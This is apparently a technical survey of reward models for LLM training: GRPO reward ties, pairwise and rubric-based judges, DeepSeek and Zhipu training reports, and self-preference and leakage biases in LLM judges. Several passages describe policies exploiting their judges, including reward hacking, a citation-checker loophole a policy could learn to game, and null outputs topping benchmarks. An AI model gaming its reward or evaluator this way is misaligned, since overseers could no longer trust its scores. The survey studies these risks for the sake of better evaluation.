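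The judge then compared each of the policy's reports with one by a stronger teacher model, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Early in training, the policy's reports were consistently worse, so nearly every score was 0.

Too much praise and too much criticism have the same effect on GRPO, because tied answers all get an advantage of 0 (a tiny number added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero):

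| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.217 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

The policy learns nothing from the first two groups, however long the critiques behind the scores. It learns from the third group to avoid the weakest answer, but not how to rank the other three. Tied groups can make up most of a training run. If each answer has a 2% chance of matching or beating the teacher, about 85% of groups of eight contain only losses.

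Xie and colleagues kept the teacher's report but replaced the verdict with a ratio. The judge reads both reports and gives each one 0 to 10 on every criterion. A program combines these into weighted totals, J(policy) and J(teacher), and calculates

J(policy) / (J(policy) + J(teacher))

A ratio of at least 0.5 earns a reward of 1. Ratios from 0.475 up to 0.5 earn 0.75, those from 0.45 up to 0.475 earn 0.5, those from 0.425 up to 0.45 earn 0.25, and anything lower earns 0. Suppose the teacher's total is 0.80 and three of the policy's reports get 0.74, 0.72 and 0.60. Under a win-or-lose reward, all three would have scored 0. Their ratios are about 0.481, 0.474 and 0.429, so they earn 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the policy can learn from the differences.

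The narrow steps suit a policy slightly weaker than its teacher. Once the policy regularly writes better reports than the teacher, every reward is 1 and the rewards tie again, unless a stronger teacher replaces the old one. Ranking reports within the group avoids this problem because it compares the policy's reports only with each other.

Xie and colleagues report that reinforcement learning substantially improved the agent's open-ended reports, but its scores fell slightly on two tests that require expert reasoning. Scoring each answer took about four minutes on average and up to thirty, so they ran scoring in parallel with training.

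### Comparing answers one criterion at a time

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) combines pairwise comparison with explicit criteria. A language model writes three to five criteria for each question in advance. The judge compares every pair of the policy's answers on each criterion, producing a table of win rates with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion.

The method gives more weight to criteria on which the answers differ widely and less to those that mostly duplicate another criterion. It combines these weights with the importance that the criteria had when they were written. Then it constructs two imaginary answers, one with the best result in every column and one with the worst. If D⁺ is an answer's distance from the best and D⁻ its distance from the worst, the reward is

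r = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

In the egg-boiling example, answer A is ten minutes and then cold water, B is three minutes, and C is ten minutes. On correct time, A and C tie and both beat B, so the win rates for A, B and C are 0.75, 0 and 0.75. On practical help, A beats both and the others tie, so the win rates are 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The method then puts the two sets of win rates on a common scale and weights them 0.6 and 0.4. A matches the best imaginary answer and gets a reward of 1, B matches the worst and gets 0, and C gets 0.6. A judge that scored the answers separately might easily have given A and C the same mark.

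Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts with this reward and with several alternatives, all using the same judge. The scores are averages over four tests of open-ended answers:

| Reward | Average score | Judge calls per group of eight | Judge tokens in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pointwise method | 56.09 | 8 | 0.07 billion |
| RRC, ranked against each other | 61.79 | 28 | 0.58 billion |
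| MatrixReward, all criteria in one call | 62.23 | 28 | 0.52 billion |
| MatrixReward, one criterion per call | 63.02 | 112 | 2.00 billion |

Most of the gain comes from comparing answers with each other. When Shen and colleagues filled the same table with separate scores for each answer, the average was only 57.86. The full method scores 1.23 points higher than RRC but uses more than three times as many tokens, so judging all the criteria in one call looks more efficient.

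The experiment also provides a clue about the control missing from Wang and colleagues' study. GOPO, one of the pointwise alternatives, uses ranked rewards and averaged 53.53, slightly below ordinary GRPO's 54.77. Ranking scores that a judge has given separately apparently doesn't reproduce the benefit of direct comparison. However, those scores came from a generative judge, which gives many ties and so leaves little to rank, and a scalar model might do better.

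### Policies that exploit the judge

In the MatrixReward experiments, the same judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, supplied the rewards and graded the final tests, which is a serious weakness. If the policy learned to write in a way that this judge overrates, its grades would rise too. The pattern of gains makes this a real concern, because MatrixReward's lead over the best pointwise method was largest on the tests that compare two answers, much as the reward does. It led by 17 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 8 on Arena-Hard v2, which are tests of this kind, but by only 2 on WritingBench and less than 1 on WildBench. Shen and colleagues warn that policies trained with such judges may adopt the judges' biases, or favour superficial qualities over accuracy and usefulness.

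Wang and colleagues' results are more reassuring, since they used GPT-5 as the final judge on the head-to-head tests and also found gains in mathematics. They saved a copy of the policy every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on 500 validation prompts, graded independently of the reward model. This helps limit exploitation, because a policy that has learned only to raise its reward model's scores should do worse in validation. But because the published scores come from the selected copy, they don't show whether the policy would have deteriorated with more training.

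Another brake is to tie part of the reward to something outside the judge's taste. Xie and colleagues had a second model check whether the web pages that a report cites support its claims. The final reward is

R = 0.75 · q + 0.25 · f · q

where q is the reward for quality and f is the share of citations that the pages support. A report with q = 0.5 and f = 0.8 gets 0.475. Perfect citations would raise that only to 0.5, and a report with q = 0 gets nothing however well it cites, so the policy can't make up for a bad report by adding easy citations. A loophole remains, because the calculation leaves out citations that the checker can't decide on. A policy could learn to replace doubtful citations with undecidable ones.

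Kim and colleagues tested whether their training signal depended on one judge's quirks. They had Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from a different company than the original judge, rescore four revisions for each of 200 prompts. The two judges chose the same best revision for 89.5% of the prompts. This makes it less likely that the critic was learning one model's quirks, though the agreement could also come from preferences that both judges share.

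## What Zhipu and DeepSeek report from their own training runs

AI companies' technical reports show which methods a company adopted for its large models, but they rarely include a control, such as a second training run that changes only the reward model. Each new model tends to differ from the last in size, data and training method, so a better score could have many causes. Adoption is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues' matched training runs, but it is still evidence that a reward works, since a company has little reason to spend a large training budget on one that failed in its own trials.

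### Rubrics for each prompt in DeepSeek-V3.2

Before it published DeepSeek-GRM, DeepSeek used its V3 chat model's judgments as feedback in V3's own training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model judged answers to open-ended questions, and DeepSeek combined the judgments by voting. On RewardBench, V3 scored 87.0 with one judgment and 89.6 with a majority vote of six. The largest gain was in reasoning, from 84.3 to 89.2.

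The 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM, published four months later, scored 86.0 with one greedy critique and 88.5 with 32 votes. The set-ups may have differed, but DeepSeek's general chat model was already about as good a judge on this test as the specialized one. A company already running such a model may have little use for a separate judge.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage of GRPO training that covers reasoning, software agents and general conversation. For reasoning and agent tasks, rules check the outcome, with further rewards or penalties for length and for keeping to one language. For general tasks, a generative reward model scores the answers using rubrics, or lists of criteria, specific to each prompt.

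V3.2's web search training combines the two approaches. One group of AI agents wrote questions about obscure subjects, others attempted them, and a checking agent kept only questions where the reference answer was right and every attempt was wrong. DeepSeek then added more ordinary requests that benefit from searching, wrote rubrics covering several aspects of quality, and used the generative reward model to score answers against them. DeepSeek aimed to train for usefulness as well as factual reliability.

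Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-GRM write new principles for each judgment, after reading the answers. With a fixed rubric for each prompt, the judge instead measures every answer in a GRPO group against the same list, and an answer can't influence which criteria apply to it. For the question about boiling an egg, the rubric might include a cooking time that sets the yolk and a way to stop the cooking. But if an answer has a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, such as unsafe advice about reheating, the judge may ignore it.

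V3.2 also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. This suits a somewhat noisy judge because small differences in reward stay small. In the earlier example of four nearly equal verdict probabilities, the lowest answer's advantage would be −0.00125 instead of −1.51.

The only reported experiment of this kind on V3.2's training tasks covers synthetic agent tasks. DeepSeek didn't publish a run that replaced the generative reward model with a scalar one, or one that replaced the rubrics with criteria the judge wrote itself.

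### The policy as its own judge in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using GRPO with rewards suited to each field. Rules or test cases can supply the reward for verifiable tasks. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek prepared training data guided by rubrics and used a generative reward model instead of a conventional scalar one.

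The policy also serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains the same network to write answers and evaluate them. DeepSeek argues that this makes the scores robust because the network can apply its reasoning ability to judging. DeepSeek also reports better performance with only a small, diverse set of human annotations. However, the arrangement could reinforce whatever the policy already tends to write.

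DeepSeek doesn't explain how it rewards good judging. The human annotations may serve as the standard, as preference labels did for DeepSeek-GRM, but this is a guess. Without an outside standard, a bias in the judge could go uncorrected, as in ConsistRM.

DeepSeek says it abandoned scalar models because they need extensive human annotation. Wu and colleagues' success with far less preference data than Skywork used is consistent with this. But language models labelled most of Skywork's pairs, so a good scalar model doesn't necessarily require much human labelling, and DeepSeek's argument is weaker against scalar models that aren't trained on human labels.

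The generative rewards reach the finished V4 models only indirectly. After training the specialists, DeepSeek combined more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation, which minimizes

loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

Here π is the new model, πᵢ is the i-th specialist, and wᵢ is that specialist's weight. The new model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used in V3.2, so even a large improvement in V4's writing could come from better rewards, better distillation or a better base model.

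V4-Pro performs well on tasks that are hard to verify. In DeepSeek's internal comparison on 3,170 everyday Chinese writing tasks, it beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 62.7% and lost on 34.1%. On 196 especially demanding writing prompts, it lost to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 45.9% to 52.0%. A model trained with the help of a generative judge can therefore write well, but a scalar reward might have produced the same result.

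DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with V3.2 on questions answered with web search. On subjective questions, V4-Pro won 28.5% of the comparisons and lost 11.1%, a lead of about 17 points. On objective questions, it won 27.3% and lost 8.7%, a lead of about 19 points. If V4's new way of training the judge had mainly improved answers that are hard to verify, the lead should have been larger on the subjective questions. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because so much else changed between the models and V3.2 had also trained with a generative reward model.

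### Did DeepSeek-GRM lead to these judges?

Like DeepSeek-GRM, the reward models used for V3.2 and V4 are generative and apply explicit criteria. DeepSeek trained V4's judge by reinforcement learning, as Liu and colleagues had trained DeepSeek-GRM. Liu and colleagues had also suggested writing principles in advance to save computation, which is close to giving each prompt its own rubric. Peiyi Wang, Runxin Xu and Shirong Ma are among those who worked on both DeepSeek-GRM and V4.

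Neither *DeepSeek-V3.2* nor *DeepSeek-V4* cites the DeepSeek-GRM paper, and their accounts of the reward models don't mention self-principled critique tuning or a meta reward model. DeepSeek does credit DeepSeekMath-V2, its model for mathematical proofs, for the reward method used in an experimental version of V3.2. People probably carried ideas from DeepSeek-GRM into the later models, but there is no documentary evidence that DeepSeek reused the GRM training method. DeepSeek-GRM's benchmark gains therefore shouldn't count as evidence about V4's judge, nor V4's results as evidence about DeepSeek-GRM.

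### Zhipu's scalar reward model

Zhipu's early reward system scored responses without writing critiques. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zhipu and Tsinghua trained the models behind the ChatGLM service, using a scalar reward model and 221,866 human comparisons. CritiqueLLM had already appeared, and the two projects shared several researchers, including Minlie Huang and Jie Tang, but the pipeline described in *ChatGLM-RLHF* doesn't include it.

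Their scalar model had several of the usual problems. It tended to prefer long answers, so Hou and colleagues grouped the training pairs by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each group, they balanced the number of pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer and the shorter one. Its scores also fluctuated during training, so they added a second term to the Bradley–Terry loss:

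extra loss = r_chosen² + r_rejected²

This term pulls the scores towards zero, so adding a constant to all of them is no longer free.

The scores still varied greatly between kinds of task, so Hou and colleagues subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Suppose a poem scores 3.1 and its reference 2.9, while a solution to a mathematics problem scores 0.6 and its reference −0.2 (invented figures). After subtraction, the poem scores 0.2 and the solution 0.8, even though the poem's raw score is higher. GRPO's group average serves a similar purpose without a separate reference answer.

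On Zhipu's internal test, the 32-billion-parameter reward model agreed with human preferences 65% of the time. That was enough to be useful. In a human evaluation with 400 Chinese prompts, people preferred the 32-billion-parameter policy after PPO training 30% of the time and the version before it 15%, with ties in the other 55%. The gains were uneven:

| Task | After PPO wins | Tie | Before PPO wins |
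|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Role-play | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% |

Hou and colleagues suggest that human preferences depend more on style and formatting than on careful reasoning. They also found that the reward model had trouble identifying errors in code. Despite the balancing, the larger policy's answers grew from about 306 to 380 tokens, while the 6-billion-parameter policy's answers became slightly shorter. This comparison has a control, but it tests whether PPO with a scalar reward is better than no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how a critique-writing model would have done.

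### Critiques join the mixture in GLM-4.5

*GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that Zhipu combined rules, a reward model, and feedback from language models. For general training, it collected about 5,000 prompts in 139 detailed categories. Annotators compared answers on qualities such as safety and factual correctness, and Zhipu trained the reward model on their choices. For the feedback from language models, it wrote separate scoring rubrics for prompts with and without an objectively correct answer.

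To train GLM-4.5 to follow instructions, Zhipu used a slightly different mixture of fixed rules, a trained reward model and what it calls a critique model. The training prompts covered 151 kinds of constraint, such as requirements about content or format. The critique model's name and task recall work by the CritiqueLLM group, which later produced IF-CRITIC to check whether instructions were followed. But Zhipu doesn't identify the critique model or explain how it was trained, so a direct link between CritiqueLLM and GLM-4.5 is an inference.

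Zhipu credits the mixture with reducing reward hacking, or over-optimization. In an instruction-following run, the reward and the score on a separate benchmark rose together, with no clear sign of hacking up to about 1,000 training steps. This is encouraging, because hacking would normally raise the reward while the benchmark score stalled or fell. But Zhipu shows no curve for a run without the critique model, so it's impossible to tell whether the critiques helped or the fixed rules were mainly responsible.

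### Strengths and weaknesses in GLM-5

In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu explains why it still combines three kinds of reward. Its "outcome reward models" appear to be the scalar kind, since it contrasts them with generative ones:

| Reward | Strength according to Zhipu | Weakness according to Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Limited to what a fixed rule can express |
| Outcome reward models | Steady scores and efficient training | Easier for a policy to exploit |
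| Generative reward models | Harder to exploit | Scores vary more |

In an invented example, a user asks for a retirement toast of under 100 words. A rule can count the words but can't measure whether the toast is moving. A scalar model gives a steady score, but the policy may learn to use a few stock phrases about friendship that always raise it. A generative model's critique may flag the stock phrases, but the model may score the same toast 6 on one attempt and 8 on the next. Zhipu hopes that each reward makes up for the weaknesses of the others.

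DeepSeek-GRM scored lower when Liu and colleagues sampled its critiques, which is consistent with the weakness Zhipu ascribes to generative models. Mixing in a scalar score remedies this with much less compute than voting. The claim that generative models are harder to exploit has less support. Auto-J's poor results on LLMBar, for example, show that writing a critique doesn't reliably stop a judge model from favoring superficially appealing answers.

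Zhipu applies the mixture to three broad goals: basic correctness, empathetic and natural conversation, and quality in specific tasks such as translation or role-play. It also adds answers by human experts as examples of style, because training only on machine-written answers tends to make a policy verbose and formulaic. Evidently Zhipu didn't expect the rewards alone to prevent this. GLM-5's reasoning training also uses judges, which are models or other evaluation systems chosen for each field, to give a right-or-wrong reward.

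GLM-5 keeps the scalar component that DeepSeek removed from V4. The companies may have different constraints. DeepSeek says it is concerned about the cost of human labels, while Zhipu says it wants to balance steady scores with resistance to exploitation. Neither company reports a run with the other's arrangement, so it is unclear which works better.

### The missing comparisons

The most useful missing experiment would be to train the same starting policy on the same prompts, once with a scalar reward and once with a generative one, and have people grade the results without knowing which was which. For V4, a further run could keep the judge's weights fixed while the policy learns, to test whether training them together helps or whether any strong judge with a rubric would work as well. For GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, the obvious experiment is an ablation that removes the rules, the scalar model and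 the generative model one at a time.

Such experiments don't need a full-sized model. For GLM-4.5, Zhipu used a smaller model to compare ways of ordering problems by difficulty, limits on answer length and methods of calculating the loss in code training. It found, for instance, that training with the full 64,000-token limit from the start worked better than raising the limit in stages. A comparison of reward models could use the same approach, although grading open-ended answers would take more resources than checking mathematics problems.

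## Measurements of self-preference and related biases

In DeepSeek-V4's training, the judge and the policy are the same network, so any preference it has for its own writing style could affect how it learns to write. Such a preference is hard to measure, because a judge that picks its own answers may be picking the better ones.

### Preference and merit

The usual test compares how often a judge prefers its own answers with how often those answers deserve to win, according to human raters or a rule that checks correctness. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the difference as the bias:

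bias = share of comparisons where the judge picks its own answer − share where its own answer is better

Suppose a judge compares its answers to 100 questions with a rival's (the figures are invented):

| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| The rival's answer is better | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time when they deserve to win 60% has a bias of 10 percentage points. A weaker judge might pick its own answers only 45% of the time when they deserve to win 30%. Its raw self-preference is lower, but its bias is higher, at 15 points.

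The subtraction can also hide errors, because the 6 cases where the judge wrongly rejected its own answer cancel some of the 16 where it wrongly chose its own. Researchers therefore also look at the second row alone, where the judge picked its own inferior answer in 16 of 40 cases, or 40%.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, multiple-choice and coding questions, where correctness can be checked by rule. The largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was usually right when it preferred its own answer. On mathematics questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly, 96.6% of its choices in its own favor were right. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time.

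Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a model answers 92 of 100 such questions correctly, and prefers its own answer on 90 of those 92 and on 7 of the 8 it gets wrong. Then 93% of its votes for itself are correct, but it still prefers its own answer 88% of the time when that answer is wrong. If such a model scored its own answers during training, its scores would be least reliable on the questions it got wrong, where it most needs correction.

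### Would any wrong answer have done?

Even the 86% doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may find a wrong solution convincing no matter who wrote it. As a control, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and had the judge vote again. If the judge in the invented example also picked the substitute in 14 of the 40 cases, authorship would explain only 2 of its 16 undeserved votes.

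They reran four earlier studies with this control, 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, about 90% of the apparent self-preference was also there when the judge had no answer of its own to prefer. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
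| Gemma-2-27B, mathematics | 42.7% | +1.4 points |
| Gemma-2-27B, code | 41.0% | +8.4 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

(The first column averages the probability of each vote, so it isn't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues' count of verdicts.)

The Qwen judge seems to favour itself, although its mathematics figure is based on only 20 questions. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at recognizing their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, which suggested that recognition might cause the preference. In the rerun, however, GPT-4 was much less likely to pick its own inferior summary than another model's. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, which isn't ideal because it comes from the same company as GPT-4.

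The control can also hide part of the bias by subtracting votes for the substitute answers. This happens if some of those answers come from the judge's own model family and the judge favours that family's answers as well as its own.

### Preference for relatives

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured the preference for relatives directly. Judges from four families compared answers by models from the same four families, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. The score for each family is its share of the available votes, with a tie counting as half:

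| Family | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

(The last column is calculated from unrounded scores.) The Qwen and Yi judges gave their own families the same 7.6-point advantage. The first column alone makes the Qwen judge look biased and the Yi judge look fair because it doesn't account for the other judges, who also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. Comparing each judge's score for its own family with its scores for other families would have put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at slightly below zero.

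The other judges could also be wrong about quality, so Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of answers. Two annotators agreed on 266 of them, and accounting for their verdicts didn't shrink the family effect. This is helpful but not decisive, since annotators who disagree on a third of the pairs may well miss small differences in quality.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares two explanations for why judges favour answers from their own model family. One is self-recognition, and the other, simpler one is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. Awuni and colleagues' data fit the second explanation fairly well. The judge assigned a typical token in its own family's answers a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference cut the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove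 that familiarity causes the preference, because the judge may find an answer both predictable and good for some third reason.

### Preference leakage

A model can also resemble a judge because it was trained on text from that judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned small "student" models on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

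The leakage score shows how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10/50, or 20%. The final score averages this over both students. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended heavily on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

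| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the data | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text wrote the data | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage isn't universal, since the leakage score between GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero even when each judge had a student trained on its outputs. The score also measures only the difference between two judges, so it doesn't show which one is less accurate.

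The judges were rarely better than chance at identifying their students' answers, so this bias doesn't seem to require self-recognition. The answers could be told apart, though, because a small classifier trained to do this identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. In another test, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style roughly halved the score for the GPT and Gemini pair, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

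The training method also mattered. The score was 5.2% when the teacher only chose between paired answers and the student learned from those choices by DPO, compared with 23.6% when the student copied the teacher's text. This is mildly reassuring, because training a policy on a reward model's scores is closer to DPO than to copying. But a long reinforcement learning run gives the policy many more chances to learn to produce outputs that the judge scores highly.

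### The risk in Auto-J, CritiqueLLM and DeepSeek-GRM

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of self-preference in any of these three judges, so readers have to infer the risk from how each was trained.

Auto-J was trained on GPT-4's judgments, so it may favour GPT-4 and models trained on GPT-4's text. The human-label filter gives its comparisons some protection by removing those in which GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model, but its ratings of single answers have no such protection. The leakage experiments don't quite cover Auto-J's case, because they tested data writers that had learned from the judge, whereas Auto-J is a judge that learned from the data writer.

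One of the tests of Auto-J allows a rough check for self-preference in GPT-4. For 232 answers, Li and colleagues had both GPT-4 and human graders compare Auto-J's critique with one by GPT-4. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 chose its own critique 45% of the time and the human graders chose GPT-4's critique 44% of the time, so there was no sign of self-preference.

GPT-4 may have slightly favoured critiques by Auto-J, which was trained on GPT-4's output. In comparisons with critiques by five other models, GPT-4 preferred Auto-J's in an average of 83% of the cases that weren't ties, and people did in 81%. Counting ties as half a win widens the gap to 83% against 74%, because people called far more ties. Li and colleagues suggest that Auto-J's clear structure may have led GPT-4 to give less weight to the content.

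Ke and colleagues concede that CritiqueLLM, like other model-based judges, has a bias towards text from its own base model, but they didn't measure it. CritiqueLLM could also favour models from the family of its teacher, GPT-4. On AlignBench, its average scores have a correlation of 0.995 with people's, so it probably didn't give a large bonus to any one of the eight models tested. Without references the correlation is 0.954, which makes such a bonus harder to rule out.

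DeepSeek-GRM may favour responses from Gemma, its base model; DeepSeek-V2.5, which wrote its first critiques; or GPT-4, which supplied some of its preference labels. Reinforcement learning on the labels should have weakened any favouritism learned from DeepSeek-V2.5, unless the labels had the same bias. Gemma-2-27B's small excess over the control in mathematics suggests that the base model isn't an especially strong source of self-preference, at least on questions with definite answers.

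When a policy scores its own answers, as DeepSeek-V4 did, group-relative training removes part of the self-preference problem. Every answer in a group comes from the same policy, so if the judge adds a point to all of them, the group average also rises by a point and the advantages stay the same. A preference for familiar text doesn't cancel in this way, because it can favor some answers in the group over others. Suppose four answers deserve 7, 6, 6 and 5, but the second is worded just as the model would most likely word it and gets two extra points. It now scores 8 and beats the best answer. Over many rounds, this could make the policy's writing more uniform and more typical of itself. DeepSeek's human annotations might prevent that, but its report doesn't include measurements of this effect.

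### Order, length and empty phrases

To stop Auto-J and CritiqueLLM from favouring an answer for its position, their developers trained them on every pair in both orders, and this seems to have worked very well. The table shows how often each judge kept its verdict when the answers changed places:

| | Base model | Trained judge | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, on its own test | 47.8% | 83.4% | 85.9% |
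| CritiqueLLM, on AlignBench without references | 42.9% | 83.1% | 84.9% |

The improvement doesn't always carry over to new data. On LLMEval, the unfamiliar test, CritiqueLLM was consistent on 86.0% of pairs. The small bilingual Auto-J was consistent on 77.2% of familiar pairs but 55.6% of the pairs in LLMEval.

Some inconsistency is just noise, and Awuni and colleagues show how to tell when it must be more than that. Suppose a judge picks the answer it considers better with probability p, independently each time. The chance that it names different winners in the two orders is

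2p(1 − p)

which can't exceed 50%. Their Gemma 2 judge reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs. To get such a figure from position alone, a judge would have to choose whichever answer came first about 88% of the time.

DeepSeek-GRM started from a Gemma 2 model of the same size and reads answers side by side, so it could have inherited a position bias, meaning a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the order. Voting offers some protection because it shuffles the answers, but a single critique has none. Scalar models that score each answer separately avoid the problem.

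Length bias affects both scalar reward models and generative judges. Zhipu's scalar reward model favoured long answers until its developers balanced the training data, and even then the larger policy's answers grew longer. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that generative judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The judges evidently rate mostly on length, whereas people distinguish long answers from wordy ones. This isn't the same as preferring long answers, but a judge that can't separate padding from detail will have trouble penalizing padding.

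Generative judges can also give high scores to text with no substance. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zheng and others in which a "null" model, which gave the same output for every question, achieved top win rates on automatic benchmarks. Auto-J's low scores on LLMBar suggest a milder form of the same weakness. Stock phrases can mislead scalar models too. No one seems to have published an experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same data and compared how easily length or empty phrases mislead them.

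### Which remedies work?

Ke and colleagues recommend using several judges with different base models. A panel of Auto-J, CritiqueLLM and GPT-4, all judges of that period, would meet this condition, but their judgments would be largely the same because the first two were trained with GPT-4 as their teacher.

A panel of less closely related judges can reduce self-preference to a minor problem. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), four models from different companies judged whether AI agents had broken ethical, legal or safety rules. In the 2026 revision, three of the four judges were more lenient towards their own runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, found violations in 38.8% of its own runs, compared with 43.8% by the median of the other judges. Yet including these self-judgments in the panel's median would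 have changed only 6 of 318 classifications, all from a violation to safe, and wouldn't have changed the ranking of the models.

Panel composition mattered more in Awuni and colleagues' comparisons. When one judge came from the same model family as one of the candidates, the outcome differed from a balanced panel's in 18.5% of cases. Some of that difference is ordinary disagreement between judges rather than favouritism. The tasks also differ. Applying a detailed rubric for misconduct leaves less room for subjective judgement than choosing between two decent answers, which is what most reward modelling involves.

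*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* points out that panels can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for longer responses. Another option is to reserve one family of models for judging and never train or test its members as policies, so that no policy judges itself. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests this but warns that the bias may persist because different families train on much of the same text.

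References probably help more, at least on questions with a right answer. With a reference, CritiqueLLM's consistency when the answer order was swapped rose from 83.1% to 89.3%. There is no matching figure for self-preference, but if most undeserved votes come from judges that fail to identify the right answer, giving them that answer should prevent many of those votes. For a poem or a piece of advice, a reference may replace the judge's preferences with those of the model that wrote the reference.

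The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict, the remedy most relevant to critique-writing judges, reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, and that long reasoning helped most. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, the benefit became inconsistent, and Qwen judges often showed more self-preference after reasoning. Both findings could hold if reasoning mainly helps a judge spot wrong answers in general. That would still be useful in a reward model, but it gives little reason to expect a written critique to remove self-preference.

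For preference leakage, the best remedy so far is a correction applied after the judge has scored the answers. The *Preference Leakage* team tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-family text. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose that answer than wrongly rejected it:

| Remedy | Difference in error rates (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
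| Different prompt | 18.3 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Reasoning first | 15.6 |
| Calibration on a held-out set | 7.3 |

Paraphrasing isn't a dependable fix. It didn't help here, although removing the answers' style had reduced the leakage score in the other test. Calibration estimates the judge's bias from separate examples and subtracts it. The policy's writing keeps changing during training, so developers would probably have to keep re-estimating the bias.

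## Audits of the critiques: do they explain the score?

Biases in a judge would matter less if developers could spot them by reading its critiques. For that to work, a critique has to be readable and true, and it has to have determined the score. Suppose a judge gives a 3 to an answer about boiling eggs and writes "three minutes leaves the yolk runny". The critique is clear and correct, but if the judge gave the 3 because the answer was short, a developer who trusts the critique won't find the length bias.

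### How readers rate the critiques

The critiques of 232 answers that gave a rough check on GPT-4's self-preference also show how readers rated Auto-J's writing. Li and colleagues had four graduate students and GPT-4 compare its critiques with those of six other models, three of which appear here:

| Rival | Rater | Auto-J's critique better | Tie | Rival's better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 46.1% | 17.7% | 36.2% |
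| | GPT-4 | 54.3% | 0.9% | 44.8% |
| ChatGPT | People | 50.4% | 31.0% | 18.5% |
| | GPT-4 | 73.7% | 2.2% | 24.1% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-13B | People | 49.1% | 34.5% | 16.4% |
| | GPT-4 | 84.5% | 0.9% | 14.7% |

When people compared critiques by Auto-J and GPT-4, they preferred Auto-J's for 107 answers and GPT-4's for 84. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is safer to call the two about equal. Auto-J's lead over its base model, LLaMA-2-chat-13B, is much clearer.

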